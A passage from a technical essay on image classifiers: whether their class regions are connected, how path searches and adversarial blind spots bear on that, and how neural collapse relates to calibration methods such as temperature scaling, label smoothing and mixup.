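folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, giving x and 1 − x the same output. A layer of two ReLU units can compute it. If each layer applies t to the output of the one before, the final output after L layers rises from 0 to 1 and falls back again 2^(L−1) times as x goes from 0 to 1. A head that predicts A where the output is close to 1 and B where it is close to 0 gives A four regions after three layers and 512 after ten.

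Training examples at the peaks and troughs would have exactly collapsed features. But the folds are a property of the layers, regardless of the training data, so folding does not require collapse.

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues guarantees connected regions for certain networks no wider than their input. It does not apply to this example because each layer is one unit wider than the input. A network that meets the theorem's conditions can still give two inputs the same feature by also giving that feature to the points between them. For example, the feature x₁ has the same value at (1, 0), at (1, 5), and at every point on the segment that joins them.

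The theorem does not cover most image classifiers. A ResNet18 adapted to CIFAR-10 typically has 65,536 units in its first layer for 3,072 input values, and it uses ReLU, which does not meet the theorem's activation condition. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, show that this condition matters by constructing a ReLU network with two inputs and no layer wider than two units in which one class has two separate regions.

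They also prove a weaker restriction that does cover ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of a class's region extends to infinity. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so valid images fill a box in input space. Any piece that enters the box must therefore reach its surface, where at least one pixel is at its minimum or maximum.

Restricting inputs to a box can also split a region that is connected in the whole space. One of the examples from Beise and colleagues simplifies to

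F(x) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1) − 2 ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) − 1/4

where the network predicts A if F is positive and B if it is negative. Valid inputs have both coordinates between −1 and 1. Along the left edge of this square, the prediction changes twice:

| Input | F | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −0.25 | B |
| (−1, 0) | 0.25 | A |
| (−1, 1) | −1.25 | B |

The two B corners are in separate pieces of the square but are connected outside it, for instance by a path that goes left from (−1, −1) to (−2, −1), up to (−2, 1) and right to (−1, 1). Multiplying F by a large constant makes the network confident at both corners without moving the boundaries. Beise and colleagues note that the same construction works with leaky ReLU, which meets the conditions of the connectivity theorem. So even where the theorem applies, it does not ensure that a class's valid images form one region.

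Ordinary tasks may not need separate regions. Beise and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on MNIST and found no jump in accuracy as the width passed 784, the number of pixels in each image.

### Confident regions close to another class

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied how collapsed features respond to changes in an image that are too small to see. Some of these changes make the feature vector jump from its own class mean to the direction of another class's mean. Its angle to that other mean is then small compared with the 96 degrees between class means in CIFAR-10, though its length varies.

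A wrong prediction alone would not imply such a leap, because the feature vector could have stopped midway between the class means, where confidence is lower. If the vector points exactly along the wrong class's mean, the confidence formula applies with s multiplied by the vector's length divided by the usual length, both measured from the centre g. For ten classes and s = 10, the confidence is 0.9999 at full length and 0.97 at half length. The network can therefore confidently predict the wrong class for an image that looks identical to a training example.

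Random noise of a similar size barely disturbed the collapsed features. The averaged network of Li and colleagues shows how a boundary can be close to an example and still be hard to hit by chance. Suppose that 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions are split evenly between the two labels. The distance from a cluster centre to the boundary is

D/‖Σ₊ cⱼ − Σ₋ cⱼ‖ = D/√(qD) = √(D/q) ≈ 17.5

The point halfway to the nearest centre with the other label is √(2D)/2, or about 39.2, away. Averaging has moved the boundary to 17.5, less than half that distance. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate has a length of about 55, much more than the distance to the boundary. But its component towards the boundary is typically only about 1, so it almost never moves an input across.

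Labelling each cluster separately moves the boundary farther from the data. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent then aligns each unit with a single cluster, and that the network tolerates input changes of order √D instead of √(D/q). On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ResNet18 networks trained on ten labels also withstood deliberate input changes better than networks trained on two merged labels. Finer labels don't guarantee this by themselves. Li and colleagues construct another network that predicts all the clusters correctly but has boundaries as close as before, though gradient descent avoids that solution.

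A nearby region of the wrong class may be part of that class's main region. In the averaged network, each label has one convex region, and the negative region extends close to the positive examples. The leaps that Su and colleagues observed could end either in an extension of the other class's main region or in a detached piece. Telling these apart requires searching for paths between confident inputs.

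The leaps seem to develop in the later layers. The deliberately changed images reduced the full network's accuracy to zero, but a simple classifier that picked the class with the nearest mean in an early layer still labelled about 40% of them correctly.

Networks can also be robust to these changes with or without collapse. Su and colleagues compared two training methods that improve robustness. Adversarial training, which trains on altered images, produced collapse for both the original and the altered images, with the same simplex arrangement. TRADES, which balances accuracy on original images against stable predictions on altered ones, left the collapse measures about ten times higher, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

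## Are those regions separate in trained networks?

The regions are probably not separate, at least in the trained image classifiers that researchers have tested. Every reported search for a path between two inputs with the same predicted label has succeeded, even when one of the inputs looks nothing like the class. Each class seems to occupy one large connected region that also contains pictures of other things.

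### Three meanings of "several regions"

The claim that a class has several confident regions can mean any of three things:

- The regions are disconnected, so every path between them leaves the class or loses confidence.
- The regions are connected, but a straight line between them crosses a loss barrier, which is a rise in loss between two inputs that the network confidently assigns to the same class.
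- There is a single connected region, but parts of it contain inputs that do not resemble the class.

The earlier classifier with a diamond-shaped boundary shows that a region can be connected even when the loss is high on the straight line between two of its examples. Its feature is h = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, its logits are 5h and −5h, and class A has examples at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). On the straight line between them, the loss for A rises from 0.000045 to about 10 at the origin, where class B has its example. On a detour through (0, 2), |x₁| + |x₂| equals 2 at every point, so the loss stays at 0.000045 and the path never leaves A's region. That region also contains the point (1000, −300), which is far from every training example.

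A coherent class must form one connected region that contains only inputs resembling the class. A barrier on the straight line between two of its inputs shows only that the region is not convex, so the class can still meet both conditions.

### Searching for a path

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested connectedness by searching for paths between pairs of inputs with the same predicted label. Their search has three steps:

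1. Take the midpoint between the two inputs. If the network gives it a different label, make the smallest change that restores the shared label.
2. Join the midpoint to each input with a straight segment, and check the network's label at closely spaced points along both segments.
3. If any point has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each segment separately.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The first image in each pair was an ordinary validation image. The second was another validation image with the same predicted label, a picture of something else changed slightly to get that label, or random noise changed in the same way. They tried 1,000 pairs of each type and found a path for every pair. The published version, *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), reports similar results for GoogLeNet, VGG-19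 and ResNet-152.

The paths had about 10 intermediate points on average but were almost straight, only about 0.01% longer than the direct distance. If two points are a distance L apart, a single bend of height δ midway between them lengthens the path by a fraction 2(δ/L)², so an excess of 0.01% corresponds to a bend of about 0.7% of L. The regions were not convex, however. A random weighted average of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, while averages of five or more images usually lost it.

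Such small detours are probably enough because class boundaries lie so close to the images. Su and colleagues found that changes too small to see can move an image into another class. A straight line between two images can therefore easily stray into a wrong class, but a tiny change can also bring it back. This sensitivity to small changes, which makes the networks easy to fool, may also make their regions easy to connect.

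Fawzi and colleagues checked only the predicted label, so their paths may pass through inputs with low confidence. They also checked only sampled points, about a ten-thousandth of the total distance apart, and they note that this does not formally certify the points in between. Certifying those points would require a bound on how fast the logits change. Suppose the gap between the two largest logits changes by at most M per unit of distance, and the samples are ε apart. Every point on the path is then within ε/2 of a sample, so a gap above Mε/2 at every sample would guarantee the label along the whole path. For deep networks, the provable values of M are usually too large for this to be practical.

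### Paths that keep confidence high

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths on which the loss stays below 0.001. This corresponds to a confidence above 0.999 at every sampled point. They used GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet and began with pairs of validation images from the same class, each with a loss of around 0.0001 or less. The bypass works as follows:

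1. Mix the two images in 1,000 evenly spaced proportions and find the mixture with the highest loss.
2. Adjust that mixture by gradient descent to lower its loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line between the images. Two penalties keep the changes small and smooth.
3. Join the adjusted mixture to each image with a straight segment, and measure the loss at 500 points along the new path.
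4. If the loss still exceeds 0.001 on a segment, repeat the procedure there.

For two photographs of jackfruit, one round was enough. The largest pixel change was between 1% and 5% of the image's largest pixel value, and the adjusted mixture was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

Paths to adversarial images were more complicated. An adversarial image has small, deliberate changes that make a network predict the wrong class. Vrabel and colleagues altered a photograph of a revolver until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball, then looked for a path from the altered image to an image of a real golf ball. After one round, the loss still rose well above 0.001 on both segments of the path. They report that further rounds removed these barriers, so the altered image belongs to the same connected region as the real golf ball.

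They also measured the loss along the straight line between the two images in each of 5,000 pairs of real images and 5,000 pairs of one real and one adversarial image, with five pairs of each kind for every ImageNet class. The barrier gap is the highest loss on the line minus the higher of the two endpoint losses.

| | Two real images | One real and one adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Median barrier gap | 0.47 | 5.30 |
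| Mean barrier gap | 1.00 | 5.19 |
| Median highest loss | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Mean highest loss | 2.27 | 5.82 |

A rise of 0.47 in the loss divides the class's probability by about 1.6, while a rise of 5.30 divides it by about 200. The difference is large enough to help detect adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used the losses along a line together with the logits had an AUROC of 98% against a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner, but only 77% against a simple one-step attack.

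These figures are weaker evidence about confident regions than the individual examples are. Subtracting the mean gap from the mean highest loss gives the average loss at the worse endpoint, which is 1.27 for pairs of real images. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.28, so GoogLeNet was not confident about many of these images. The figures also cover only straight lines. Vrabel and colleagues found a path in every example where they tried the bypass, but they do not report trying it on all 10,000 pairs.

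### Untrained networks and the percolation conjecture

Existing theorems do not explain why these regions are connected. One theorem guarantees one region per class, but most image classifiers are too wide for it to apply. Limited capacity does not explain the connection either, because *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that deep ReLU networks can form exponentially more separate regions than shallow ones.

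Connectedness does not seem to require training either. Vrabel and colleagues took a ResNet18 with random weights and optimised two noise images until their loss for a chosen class fell below 0.0005. Two rounds of the bypass joined the images by a path of four straight segments, with loss below 0.001 throughout. The network had not been through the terminal phase, so connectedness does not require neural collapse.

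They then tracked straight-line barriers between synthetic images during the first 30 epochs of training. The barriers fell early, then levelled off and became more variable. The experiment did not measure collapse, so it does not show whether collapse raises or lowers barriers.

Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that connectedness comes from the large number of input dimensions. They borrow from percolation theory, which studies how randomly filled cells in a grid link up. If each cell is filled independently with probability p, the filled cells form small clusters when p is low and one giant cluster when p is above a critical value. This value is about 0.59 on a two-dimensional square grid, and it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions because each cell has more neighbours.

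The conjecture concerns networks with random weights. It states that if two random inputs have nearly the same output, there is almost always a path between them on which the output stays within a small tolerance δ. The chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. The argument runs as follows:

1. A small change to the input can cause only a limited change in the output. One can therefore divide the input space into cubes so small that the output varies by less than δ within each cube.
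2. Label each cube with an interval of width δ that contains its outputs. Any path through neighbouring cubes with the same label keeps the output within δ.
3. Suppose that the labels of different cubes are independent and that each label has probability p. The cubes with a given label then behave like the full cells in a percolation grid.

Let P be the probability that a cube belongs to the giant cluster for its label. A cube is outside the cluster only if it has no neighbour that both shares its label and belongs to the cluster. Counting d neighbours per cube gives

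1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ exp(−dpP)

With p = 0.001 and the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, P is about 0.945, so around 5.5% of the cubes are cut off. With the 150,528 input values of a standard ImageNet image, the share cut off is about e^(−150), which is practically zero.

This is not a theorem because the labels are not independent. Neighbouring cubes contain almost identical inputs, so their labels are strongly correlated even before training. Vrabel and colleagues expect the correlation to help, since it makes neighbours more likely to share a label.

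But positive correlation does not guarantee that a class forms one connected region. With the earlier feature |x₁| − 1, neighbouring cubes nearly always agree, yet class A has two separate regions in any number of dimensions. This example uses hand-chosen weights, so it does not refute a conjecture about random weights, but a proof of that conjecture would have to show that random networks rarely produce this kind of layout.

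The conjecture also allows exceptions for outputs that are very rare. High confidence may be such an output in an untrained network, since the researchers had to use optimisation to find confident inputs. For trained networks, they only speculate that training favours functions that change little between similar inputs, which would explain why the paths are nearly straight.

### One region with many unrelated images

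The altered revolver in the golf-ball region is not an isolated case. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, describe a way to move from an image of one class to a near-copy of almost any other image without losing the network's confidence in the original class. In one example, they start with a photograph of a goose and move towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. Each step has three parts:

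1. Find the direction from the current image to the terrier, and the gradient of the loss for "goose" at the current image.
2. Remove the part of the direction that lies along the gradient, because moving that way would change the confidence. Take a step in what remains.
3. Add a small correction that lowers the loss, and stop if confidence has fallen too far below its starting value.

The final image looks like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 still classifies it as a goose with very high confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet images with five targets each. The final image typically differed from its target by 0.008 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 of the 255 steps between black and white.

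The search can follow a curved route, but the network also stays confident along the straight line from the goose to the final image. Confidence in the original class averaged 0.96 along such lines, compared with 0.99 at the starting images. For DeiT-S, a transformer, it averaged 0.94 along the lines and 0.85 at the starting images. Confidence could still drop briefly along a line despite a high average, so these figures do not show that every point would pass a strict threshold.

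Balasubramanian and colleagues describe this structure as star-like, with the goose photograph at the centre and straight limbs extending towards pictures of other classes. A set is star-shaped if it has a centre from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the set. Any star-shaped set is connected, because a path between any two of its points can go through the centre.

The limbs form only part of the class's region, and the whole region is probably not star-shaped around a typical photograph. If it were, straight lines from that photograph to other images the network confidently assigns to the class would cross no large barriers, but the measurements on GoogLeNet show large barriers between real and adversarial images.

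Confidence is less consistently high between the limbs. For each starting image, Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled points from the triangle formed by that image and two of the final images. In the ordinary ResNet-50, average confidence in the original class was 0.56, and 51% of the points were no more than 0.1 below the starting confidence. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figures were 0.83 and 79%, although its final images were farther from their targets. Training for robustness against small changes had therefore broadened these regions in directions that lead to unrelated images.

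Ordinary adversarial images gave a different result. Balasubramanian and colleagues altered images so that the network predicted a chosen class, then drew a straight line from each one to a real image of that class. Across 1,000 pairs, the median confidence fell almost to zero partway along the line, which agrees with the high barriers in GoogLeNet. Both methods can turn a terrier picture into one the network classifies as a goose, but only one keeps the network confident along the straight line to the original goose photograph. The presence of a barrier therefore does not reliably show whether an input resembles its class.

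The number of input dimensions, d, helps explain why there are so many limbs. At any point, keeping a logit constant rules out movement in only one direction, that of its gradient. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small pieces of input space, so a line that crosses n pieces typically leaves d − n directions perpendicular to all n gradients. As long as n is much smaller than d, most directions remain available for moving towards an unrelated image.

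The evidence from these networks counts against disconnected confident regions but supports the view that classes are not coherent. A single region can contain both geese and near-copies of terriers. In GoogLeNet, Vrabel and colleagues connected a synthetic image that partly resembled a golf ball to one that was only fine-grained noise. A method that looked for detached regions would miss all of these inputs.

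### Tests with loops and lines

*Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) extends the path test to newer networks and examines whether connected regions contain holes. A connected region can still have a hole. In the diamond example, A's region surrounds B's, so a loop around the diamond cannot shrink to a point without crossing B. Swaminathan and Akgün used the path search of Fawzi and colleagues to join four images with the same predicted label into a loop. They then tried to fill the loop with a surface made of small patches, moving any new corner with the wrong label back into the class.

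They tested one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on six networks, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16. All 6,000 loops could be filled. Since each loop has four sides, the experiment also repeats the path test on 24,000 pairs of images. As in the original test, they checked the predicted label, not the confidence.

To check that the method could fail, Swaminathan and Akgün applied it to an artificial region with a known hole. The method left the loop unfilled when the hole's radius was at least 0.5 grey levels per pixel, but it missed holes with a radius of 0.25 or less. The result for trained networks therefore does not rule out very small holes.

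Loops were harder to fill in untrained networks. On CIFAR-100, the method filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. The other 643 reached the limit on how finely the method could divide the surface, so they may still have been possible to fill. One untrained network predicted a single class for all 10,000 test images, so Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average logit to make the predictions more varied. This changed the regions themselves, which makes the comparison with trained networks imperfect.

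Straight lines still cross several regions in trained networks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, drew lines between random pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and counted the stretches over which the predicted label stayed the same. A ResNet18 averaged 3.26 stretches per line after 200 epochs, about 1.4 more than the minimum for a network that classifies the endpoints correctly. That minimum is about 1.9 because about 90% of random pairs come from different classes and need at least two stretches. *Neural Expansion* (2026) describes a similar pattern for lines between training and test images of the same class, some of which keep one label while others cross several classes.

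These counts do not contradict the path tests because, as Li, Xu and colleagues point out, a region connected in the full input space can appear as separate pieces on a line or plane through it. On CIFAR-10, networks with fewer pieces tended to have a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 for each of three architectures. The average count was almost the same at epochs 100 (3.25) and 200 (3.26). If the features continued to collapse during that time, which the researchers did not measure, the collapse did not reduce the number of pieces.

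### What path searches can miss

Finding a path between two inputs shows that they are connected, unless the path leaves the region between sampled points. A failed search may have missed a path, so proving that the inputs are separate requires showing that a boundary blocks every path. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) presents an exact method for finding the shape of a ReLU network's decision boundary, including how many connected pieces it has. But Li, Xu and colleagues note that counting regions across the full space of images can be computationally intractable.

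Path tests also provide little information about regions that contain none of the chosen inputs. Suppose that every class had one detached piece containing a share f of its images. If two images were drawn at random from the same class, exactly one would be in the detached piece with probability 2f(1 − f). If none of 1,000 random pairs failed the test, the 95% upper confidence limit on this probability would be about 0.3%, so f would be below about 0.15%. The test would miss a detached piece of any size if it contained no natural images. Fawzi and colleagues also started from altered noise, which covers some of that space but far from all of it.

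The limits on pixel values are probably a smaller problem. Swaminathan and Akgün allowed inputs outside the valid range, where separate pieces can join, as in the example from Beise and colleagues. But a straight line between two valid images contains only valid pixel values, and the paths these searches found stay very close to such lines.

A single path also does not measure how much of the input space a class occupies. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) studied this by taking a training image of another class and optimising it towards the chosen class, allowing changes in only a limited number of random directions. For a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 of the 3,072 possible directions were typically enough to reach 50% confidence. By their measure, each class's region has an effective dimension above 3,000.

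The effective dimension grew with the size of the training set. Fort and colleagues suggest that extra examples may join previously separate regions, but they did not test this by looking for paths between them. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks reduced the effective dimension, which suggests that the networks' confident regions extend in different directions.

Effective dimension also doesn't measure volume. A flat 3,000-dimensional plane in a 3,072-dimensional space has an effective dimension of 3,000 but a volume of zero. An optimiser can therefore easily reach a class's region even if random inputs almost never fall inside it.

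## What does collapse do to calibration on familiar data?

Collapse tends to make a network overconfident on familiar data. It pushes confidence on the training examples towards 1, and much of that confidence carries over to test inputs, including some that the network gets wrong. A user can correct the average confidence after training, but it is harder to correct a network that gives right and wrong answers nearly the same confidence.

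### Why confidence keeps growing

During the terminal phase, the loss keeps falling because confidence keeps rising. For a collapsed network, the confidence formula gives a loss at each class mean of

loss = log(1 + (K − 1) exp(−sK/(K − 1)))

With ten classes, the loss is 0.034 at s = 5 and 0.00013 at s = 10. Raising s by 1 divides the loss by about 3 without changing any prediction. Training can raise s by lengthening either the weight vectors or the centred class means. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) calls the growth of the weights "weight magnification" and argues that cross-entropy inherently encourages it.

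Weight decay limits this growth. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved the unconstrained features model exactly for K classes with n examples each. Their solution implies that, unless the decay is strong enough to shrink the features to zero, the confidence at each class mean is

1 − (K − 1)√n λ

where λ is the geometric mean of the decay strengths on the weights and the features. Doubling both strengths doubles the distance between the confidence and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found a similar effect in a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

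A larger scale increases the loss on each confident mistake in the test data. A test input at the wrong class mean has a loss of about sK/(K − 1), which is 5.6 at s = 5 and 11.1 at s = 10. If 5% of test inputs are at a wrong mean and the rest are at the right one, raising s from 5 to 10 increases the average test loss from 0.31 to 0.56, while accuracy stays the same. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* reports this pattern in a real network. The network's average test loss rose after epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. Misclassified inputs accounted for the whole rise, while the loss on correctly classified inputs kept falling.

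### Collapse on test data

The calculation above places every test input exactly on a class mean. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, examined whether this happens. They defined two forms of collapse on test data:

- **Weak test collapse:** as training continues, the feature vector of every test input converges to one of K points, which may be the point for the wrong class.
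- **Strong test collapse:** the feature vector of every test input converges to the point for its most probable class.

Each definition must hold for training sets of any size. This makes strong test collapse unrealistic, since a network trained on only ten images would have to classify test inputs as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, for example by adding layers that replace a network's features with a code for its predicted class. But an ordinary network is unlikely to map a continuous range of images to exactly K points.

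Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps and measured the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them. The ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. To test for the weak form of collapse, they measured the spread of the test features around the ten best-fitting cluster centres, and the ratio also stayed well above zero. They found no test collapse with DenseNet and VGG networks or on four other image datasets.

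Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the test features became tighter but the training features became looser. They stopped each run at the same low loss, and expect the training features to collapse fully if training continues forever, however many images are used. They conclude that collapse is "primarily an optimization phenomenon", meaning it describes how well a network fits its training set, not how it handles new inputs.

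Test features can still tighten enough to affect calibration. Guo, Ross and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs and followed its misclassified test images. Their features clustered more and more tightly around the mean of the wrongly predicted class. After epoch 350, the loss on these images rose, and so did the expected calibration error on the whole test set. The researchers attribute this to excessive within-class collapse, but the learning rate also dropped tenfold at epoch 350, so the timing alone does not establish the cause.

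### An example with complete test collapse

Suppose a network with ten classes and s = 10 shows weak test collapse, meaning that every test input lands exactly on some class mean. Suppose also that 95% land on the right one. Every prediction then has a confidence of 0.9999, which exceeds the accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

One remedy is to divide all the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. In the confidence formula, this replaces s with s/T. To bring the confidence down to 0.95, T must satisfy

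exp((10/9) × (10/T)) = 9 × 0.95/0.05 = 171

so T = (100/9)/ln 171, or about 2.16. Confidence now matches accuracy, and the expected calibration error is zero.

Every answer has a confidence of 0.95, whether it is right or wrong, so a user can't use confidence to choose which answers to double-check. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 50%. Changing the temperature would not help, because every input has the same ten logits in a different order.

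Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, trained a network much like the overconfident one in this example. They fixed the weights of the head in a simplex arrangement and trained the rest of a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. With weight vectors of length 10, the error rate and the expected calibration error were both 7.85%. The match suggests that confidence averaged almost 100% across right and wrong answers together.

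With weight vectors of length 1, accuracy was almost the same, at 92.0%, but the calibration error was 66.9%. Average confidence must therefore have been only about 25%. The two networks' average confidences are close to what the confidence formula gives for s = 10 and s = 1. Choosing a suitable temperature reduced their calibration errors to 1.81% and 0.77%.

### Accuracy in the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues view collapse more favourably. They found that test accuracy and robustness to small input changes improved during the terminal phase, and they argue that the symmetric geometry brings both benefits.

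Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, offer an explanation based on margins. The margin between two classes is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the rival logit over the training examples. Their upper bound on test error includes terms of the form

(complexity of the network family)/(margin)

After training error reaches zero, further training can pull the examples nearest a boundary towards their class means, which widens the margin and tightens the bound. Multiplying all the logits by a constant would not tighten the bound, because the complexity would grow by the same factor. The growth in norms that raises confidence therefore does not explain the better accuracy.

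The same work contains evidence that collapse does not determine test accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained networks towards simplex arrangements that differed only in their rotation or in which class occupied which corner. All the networks reached 100% training accuracy and almost minimal loss, but their test accuracies were very different.

Hui and colleagues found that collapse can also make features less useful for other tasks. They first trained a network to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, then retrained it on the eight original classes in those groups. Versions with more collapse after the first stage were less accurate after the second.

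Longer training can harm calibration even when it improves accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. During one period of training, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its test loss rose as its probabilities became less reliable.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling for calibrating neural networks. The method keeps the trained network fixed and chooses the T that minimizes cross-entropy loss on held-out examples. In the example with complete test collapse, this also gives T = 2.16, because the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy.

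The temperature must be fitted on held-out examples because the training set would give the wrong value. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that if the network classifies every example in the set correctly, lowering the temperature T toward zero keeps reducing the loss while making the network even more confident. The norms grow during training for the same reason. A single misclassified example is enough to give a unique best temperature above zero.

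Temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues also tried a separate scaling factor for each class, but the fitted factors were nearly equal, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits. A more flexible method, which multiplied the logits by a full matrix, overfitted the held-out data and raised the 110-layer ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%.

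Temperature scaling never changes which class has the largest logit, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. The temperature is fitted on held-out inputs and can fail on inputs far from them.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing limits the scale during training instead of correcting it afterwards. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with 1 − δ + δ/K, and the target of 0 for each other class with δ/K. With ten classes and δ = 0.05, the targets are 0.955 and 0.005. The loss is then lowest at a finite logit gap of ln(0.955/0.005), or about 5.25. This corresponds to s = 4.7, close to the 4.6 that the temperature produced in the earlier example.

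Although label smoothing limits confidence, it strengthens collapse. Ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct class. The smoothed loss also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, and is lowest when the wrong classes share it equally, as they do in a simplex arrangement. Guo, Ross and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing produced tighter class clusters, a more exact simplex arrangement, and much shorter weight and feature vectors.

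They measured expected calibration error with δ = 0.05, before and after temperature scaling. STL-10 is another collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature | Label smoothing | Label smoothing with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.13% | 1.41% (T = 1.4) | 3.78% | 1.89% (T = 0.9) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.89% | 5.56% (T = 1.3) | 6.73% | 6.52% (T = 1.1) |
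| STL-10 | 10.51% | 1.30% (T = 1.5) | 12.51% | 2.12% (T = 0.6) |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing improved calibration on two of the three datasets compared with ordinary cross-entropy. On STL-10, it made the network underconfident, so the best temperature was below 1. After temperature scaling, cross-entropy was better calibrated on all three. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute this to the stronger collapse under label smoothing, which makes wrong answers more confident relative to right ones. The explanation fits the example with complete test collapse, but the differences are all less than one percentage point.

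Standard label smoothing applies the same rule to every example. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes it as encouraging lower confidence on all samples. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) instead adjust the smoothing to the length of each example's feature vector, which they treat as a sign of confidence. They designed the method to correct both overconfidence and underconfidence, and they report lower calibration errors on image benchmarks with no loss of accuracy.

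### Mixup

Mixup trains the network on weighted averages of pairs of examples. For inputs x and x′ with labels y and y′, it draws a random weight r between 0 and 1 and uses

input: rx + (1 − r)x′
label: ry + (1 − r)y′

An image that is 60% cat and 40% truck therefore has target probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training penalises the network for being nearly certain of either class.

In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined how training with mixup affects the features of wide ResNets and vision transformers. Mixtures of two images from the same class still gathered at the corners of a simplex. Mixtures of different classes formed channels along the boundaries between classes, with the most even mixtures near the middle of each channel. Without mixup, the space between the corners had no such clear structure.

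Fisher and colleagues argue that the channels explain why mixup can improve calibration. If the features of test images are noisy versions of those in the channels, an image near the middle of a channel gets a low-confidence prediction and is also more likely to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Confidence and accuracy then drop together, which cannot happen when every test input is at a corner. This account is plausible but depends on how closely ordinary test images resemble mixtures.

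Ni and colleagues compared these methods with their own, BalCAL, which averages the predictions of an ordinary head and a fixed simplex head. It adjusts the balance between the two heads during training to keep average confidence slightly below training accuracy. The table gives expected calibration errors without temperature scaling. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

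| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Mixup | BalCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 6.38% | 2.79% | 2.56% | 0.76% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 21.63% | 6.03% | 4.51% | 4.21% |
| SVHN, wide ResNet | 3.32% | 3.77% | 3.75% | 0.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.38% | 1.59% | 3.85% | 1.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 3.98% | 1.35% |

Label smoothing and mixup helped most on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network was most overconfident. On SVHN, both made calibration slightly worse, and mixup also did so for the ResNet-101. With mixup on CIFAR-10, the network became increasingly underconfident as Ni and colleagues used evenly mixed examples more often.

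### Current architectures

Many newer image classifiers are underconfident on familiar data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, three designs that benefit from extensive pretraining and newer regularisation methods. On ImageNet, all three gave confidences that were too low on average.

ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 9.4%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the transformer, which made ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two.

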